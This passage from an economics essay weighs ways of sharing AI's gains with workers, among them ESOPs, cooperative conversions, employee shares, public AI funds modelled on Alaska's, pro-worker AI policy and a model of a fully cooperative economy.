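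The effect on hiring is less clear. In the 2024 results, job advertisements rose after robots arrived in both types of plant, but rose more in conventional ones once the researchers adjusted for size. In a later presentation, Adrianto and Ben-Ner report a larger rise in labor demand at companies with ESOPs. Advertisements are a poor measure of labor demand because a plant that keeps its workers longer needs to advertise less.

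There is some evidence that employees' jobs are safer when they own more of the company. *Employee Ownership, Employment, and Work-from-Home in the Covid-19 Shock* uses a survey of nearly 750 American firms in spring 2020. Firms in which an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) held the majority of shares kept a larger share of their jobs than other firms, and the difference grew with the ESOP's stake. But the pandemic was a temporary shock, so the finding may not apply to lasting changes from AI.

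Research on unions and works councils covers the opposite case, in which workers have a say but no ownership. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives used more robots and advanced digital tools, such as big data analytics. An earlier version, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), found a similar link with AI tools for analyzing data.

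Firms with worker representatives may use more technology for reasons other than representation. To test whether representation itself has an effect, Belloc and colleagues used an Italian rule that lets workers set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees, and compared firms just above and just below this size. Representation raised the chance that a firm acquired advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points but had no significant effect on robots. Firms above the threshold also did more training, and there was no sign of a change in hiring, departures or the mix of workers. The technology results depended partly on the statistical method.

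*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) found that when robots arrived at German plants, existing workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs if the plant had a works council. Belloc and colleagues also cite a 2019 German study by Genz and others, in which works councils reduced the use of digital technology except in plants where many people did physically demanding work. Workers with a say in decisions may therefore accept machines more readily when they take over unpleasant tasks.

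None of this shows what members of a cooperative would do about AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* calls the influence of worker voice on AI "largely unstudied". *Cooperatives in the Twin Transition* (2026), a study of 15 digital and green technologies in industrial cooperatives, also notes that there is little evidence on cooperatives.

### Owning the robots

If AI replaces labor, income moves from workers to the owners of AI and of the firms that use it. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman argued in *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World* (2015) that workers should therefore own a substantial stake in the machines that compete with them. Workers whose pay fell would then also have income from capital.

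Workers would need a large ownership stake to replace lost pay. If capital returns 5 percent a year, a worker needs $400,000 to replace $20,000 of annual pay, and $1.2 million to replace a $60,000 salary. The average employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) account, about $180,000, would bring in $9,000 a year.

Which companies a worker owns shares in also matters. A translator with shares in a translation agency could lose both job and savings if AI makes translation almost free. Shares in AI suppliers would be better insurance, because they would probably rise for the same reason that the translator's pay fell. Freeman's argument is therefore a better case for owning shares in many companies than for cooperatives or ESOPs, which give workers a stake only in their employer.

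Jack Moriarty, writing for the US think tank American Compass, defends ESOPs against the charge that they concentrate workers' savings in one company. Employees normally pay nothing for their shares, and companies with ESOPs often offer a separate, diversified retirement plan. This is a good reply to that charge, but ESOP shares give workers little protection against AI because they lose value when AI undercuts the employer.

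Freeman's proposal also leaves open how people without savings would get the shares. Anyone already out of work can't get them from an employer.

### Conversions and employee shares

Workers can buy a profitable company with its future earnings, so selling more companies to their workers would give people capital without using their savings. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Marjorie Kelly argues that buying existing firms is a surer route than starting new ones. The Evergreen Cooperatives in Cleveland began with three start-ups, but only one thrived, a laundry with 200 worker-owners. Its members have received yearly bonuses of $8,000 to $11,000. Evergreen's fund later bought five existing firms and converted them into cooperatives.

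Kelly wants more funds that approach retiring owners and handle the whole purchase, so the owner only has to agree. She counts 53 North American funds that finance employee ownership, compared with 13 that focused on it in 2021. Americans over 55 own 2.9 million businesses with 32 million workers. Kelly suggests that 8.2 million workers might benefit if a tenth of these businesses converted, but a tenth of 32 million is only 3.2 million.

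The main objection is that these firms would mostly buy AI, not sell it. Many are small and face strong competition, so their customers may receive most of the savings from AI, as in the last row of the price table. Workers would also hold much of their wealth in one small company.

Employee shares in large companies are a more direct way to share AI profits. Joseph Blasi, who studies employee ownership at Rutgers University, thinks people have focused too much on majority ownership. In an ImpactAlpha interview, he says that an ESOP that owns just 3 percent of ExxonMobil can be worth several hundred thousand dollars to the average employee. He would require the companies that dominate AI to offer shares to all their employees, as a condition of using common resources such as energy and internet infrastructure. He thinks they could easily include part-time workers, contractors and suppliers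 too.

Some companies that supply AI hardware already share their gains with employees. According to Kelly, the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix began paying 10 percent of its yearly profit to employees as bonuses in 2021. After pressure from its own workers, its larger rival Samsung announced stock and bonuses for all staff, which *Fortune* estimated could be worth $20,000 to each of 260,000 employees.

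Such plans help employees of successful companies, many of whom are already well paid. In the example of the 100-person firm, the 30 people who lose their jobs would get nothing from a share plan at the AI supplier. By Moriarty's count, ESOPs in private companies give only about three million American workers a significant stake. Extending them would still leave out people who work for governments or charities, and anyone without a job.

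### Public funds

Blasi also proposes public funds that would own shares in AI and pay people an income whether or not they work for an AI company. His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has invested some of the state's oil money since 1977. It holds $85 billion and pays each resident between $1,000 and $3,000 a year.

Each US state would have its own AI fund, alongside a federal one. Blasi lists six sources of money for the state funds:

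- an initial payment from the state treasury
- tax-free state bonds
- a tax on the AI industry's use of the internet, electricity and real estate
- gifts from billionaires
- interest-free loans from the US Treasury or the Federal Reserve
- stock options that AI companies would issue to the fund each year, equal to 1 percent of their shares

Alaska received its oil money without buying anything, but an AI fund that borrows has to buy shares at a price that already reflects the profits investors expect. Suppose a fund borrows $10 billion at 4 percent interest to buy AI shares. If the shares return 8 percent in a year, the fund has $400 million left to pay out after interest. If they fall by 30 percent, it loses $3 billion and still owes $400 million in interest. Borrowing therefore lets the public make the same bet as other investors, while taxes and free stock options transfer some of the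 gains from AI to the public, though the options are worth something only if share prices rise.

A fund limited to AI would put public money into a single industry. The Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the expected profits (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026). A fund that also held shares in other industries would be safer but would earn less if AI companies did unusually well.

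Matching the size of Alaska's fund nationally would also be hard. Alaska has about 740,000 people, and its fund holds roughly $115,000 for each of them. A fund with as much per person for the whole United States would need about $39 trillion. A new fund would have to start much smaller and pay fewer people.

Blasi would have the funds first pay retirees whose jobs AI had affected, then affected workers close to retirement, and then put money into accounts for young children. A 35-year-old who lost a job to AI would have to wait. At first, the funds would exclude the top 10 percent of earners and require recipients to do some community work each week. Without exemptions, that requirement could exclude people who are too ill to work or who care for relatives. Blasi expects the funds to cover more people as they grow.

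Governments can also cut the dividend, as Blasi complains Alaska's politicians have done to balance the state budget. New Mexico instead uses its $67 billion fund to help pay for schools and early childhood education. This also benefits people without jobs, but families can't choose how to spend the money.

### Could cooperatives own the AI?

Cooperatives could also try to collect the supplier's share, which in the example is the $600,000 a year that the firm pays for AI. In *Cooperative AI?*, Scholz and Tortorici want cooperatives, public institutions and social movements to own AI together, so that the people it affects decide what it does. They point to projects such as models for regional languages and forecasts for small farms.

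The main obstacle to spreading AI's gains through worker ownership is raising enough capital. Reuters reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. A cooperative would need five million members contributing $60,000 each to raise that much. Mondragon's 2025 profit of €619 million is roughly one four-hundredth of that amount. Lenders also want borrowers to put up some of their own capital, which most cooperatives lack.

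Instead of building the most advanced model, a cooperative can adapt one that its developer lets anyone download, and run it on rented computers. This costs far less, but the owners of the chips and data centers still collect rent. Scholz and Tortorici suggest that towns could provide resources in return for a stake that doesn't give them control. Taxpayers would then share the risk that the equipment is soon out of date or that people prefer a commercial service.

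Cooperative ownership also doesn't guarantee that everyone can join. Scholz and Tortorici give the example of a bus cooperative whose members must each own a bus. They also cite a 2022 study by Reibstein and Schlachter, which found that white men held a disproportionate share of the capital and leadership positions in American worker cooperatives. A data cooperative could charge much less to join, but its members would then supply less of the money it needs.

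### Changing what AI does

All these proposals would distribute the gains after AI has changed the work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, would instead steer AI toward uses that make workers' skills more valuable.

They distinguish five kinds of new technology. It can make workers more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks that need human expertise. They argue that only the last kind is unambiguously good for workers. The others may still benefit society, but they can also lower some people's pay.

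Two of the three imaginary tools they describe for aircraft maintenance illustrate the difference. An "automator" would give such detailed instructions that anyone with a screwdriver could do the repairs, which would make trained mechanics less valuable. An "assistant" would analyze a trained mechanic's photos and measurements, suggest tests and provide realistic practice cases. In the example of the 100-person firm, a tool like the assistant might let all 100 people take on work they couldn't do before, so the firm would need their skills more.

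Acemoglu and colleagues believe that the market produces too few such tools, because AI developers and their business customers expect to earn more from automation, and many AI researchers see building machines that surpass people as the highest goal. They consider nine kinds of policy, including public investment in AI for health care and education, reform of a tax system that favors investment in machines, stronger competition, and protection against companies that copy workers' expertise. Their list also includes worker voice but not worker ownership.

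This approach could help workers at every kind of firm without requiring them to invest. It would do much less for people outside paid work, and governments would have to judge in advance which tools will create new tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs, partly because it makes too many mistakes to work alone, though that reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

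Worker ownership and efforts to steer AI development toward tools that preserve the value of workers' skills could support each other. If two tools are equally profitable, members of a cooperative have a reason to choose the one that preserves the value of their skills, while investors don't. But members can choose only among the tools that AI developers offer.

*Strike while AI is hot*, by the British think tank IPPR, proposes giving employees more influence without ownership. Employers would have to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, unions would have new bargaining rights, and workers would sit on company boards. A levy would pay for benefits that people keep when they change jobs, such as training, legal help or union membership. These benefits would reach people with little power at any one workplace. However, the plan wouldn't give workers a right to a share of the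 profits from AI, so they would still have to bargain for one.

### An economy made up of cooperatives

If every firm were a cooperative, all workers would have a claim on their firm's surplus. *Economic Growth in a Cooperative Economy* (Brzustowski and Caselli, 2024) models such an economy and compares it with a capitalist one. The model isn't about AI, but it addresses the related concern that sharing the surplus this way would leave less to share.

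In the model, people work for about 25 years when they are young, then live for about 25 years on savings or payments from their former firm. In the capitalist economy, people save part of their wages and later rent out their capital to firms. In the cooperative economy, each firm owns its capital collectively. Its young members decide how much to invest, and its former members receive a fixed share of its output, like a pension. Without this pension, young members would invest nothing because of the horizon problem.

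All workers are identical, members of the same generation receive equal pay, and markets are perfectly competitive. Firms produce according to this equation:

*Q* = *A* × *K*^*α* × (*L* − *m*)^*β*

Here *Q* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* is the general level of productivity. The firm needs *m* workers for overhead before it can produce anything. Brzustowski and Caselli chose *α* = 0.33 and *β* = 0.55 to match American data, which implies that overhead takes up 18 percent of a capitalist firm's workforce.

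Cooperatives in the modeled economy are too small. In a simple version of the model, they have only about 35 workers for every 100 in a capitalist firm. Both firms need 18 people for overhead, which is more than half of the cooperative's members but only 18% of the capitalist firm's workers. Members don't want the cooperative to grow because each newcomer leaves less capital per person and adds another claim on the firm's future pension payments. A capitalist firm can rent more capital when it hires, but a cooperative in the model can't.

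| Difference from the capitalist economy | Simple version | Main version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of smaller firms on output | −22% | −31% |
| Effect of different saving on output | −29% | +5% |
| Total output per worker | −45% | −27% |

The two versions differ in how willing people are to shift their spending between youth and old age. In the main version, people in the cooperative economy would need extra consumption worth 28 percent of its GDP to be as well off as people in the capitalist one.

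These losses depend heavily on the rule that cooperatives can't rent capital. When Brzustowski and Caselli let individuals save and rent their capital to cooperatives, the two economies became identical. Existing cooperatives can borrow and lease equipment, and those in France show little sign of being too small to be efficient, so a loss of 27 percent is a poor forecast. The model also leaves out monopoly, pollution and employers' power to hold down wages. Brzustowski and Caselli acknowledge that these omissions bias the comparison toward capitalism.

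AI could raise or lower cooperatives' output relative to that of capitalist firms. If it makes output depend more on capital, the model's cooperatives lose more from being small, but they also save more relative to capitalist firms. As *α* rises, their relative output first falls and then rises. The model can't show whether the gains would be shared fairly, because all its workers are identical and its cooperatives all end up with the same amount of capital. In practice, members of a cooperative that owned valuable AI could earn far more than members of one that had to rent it.
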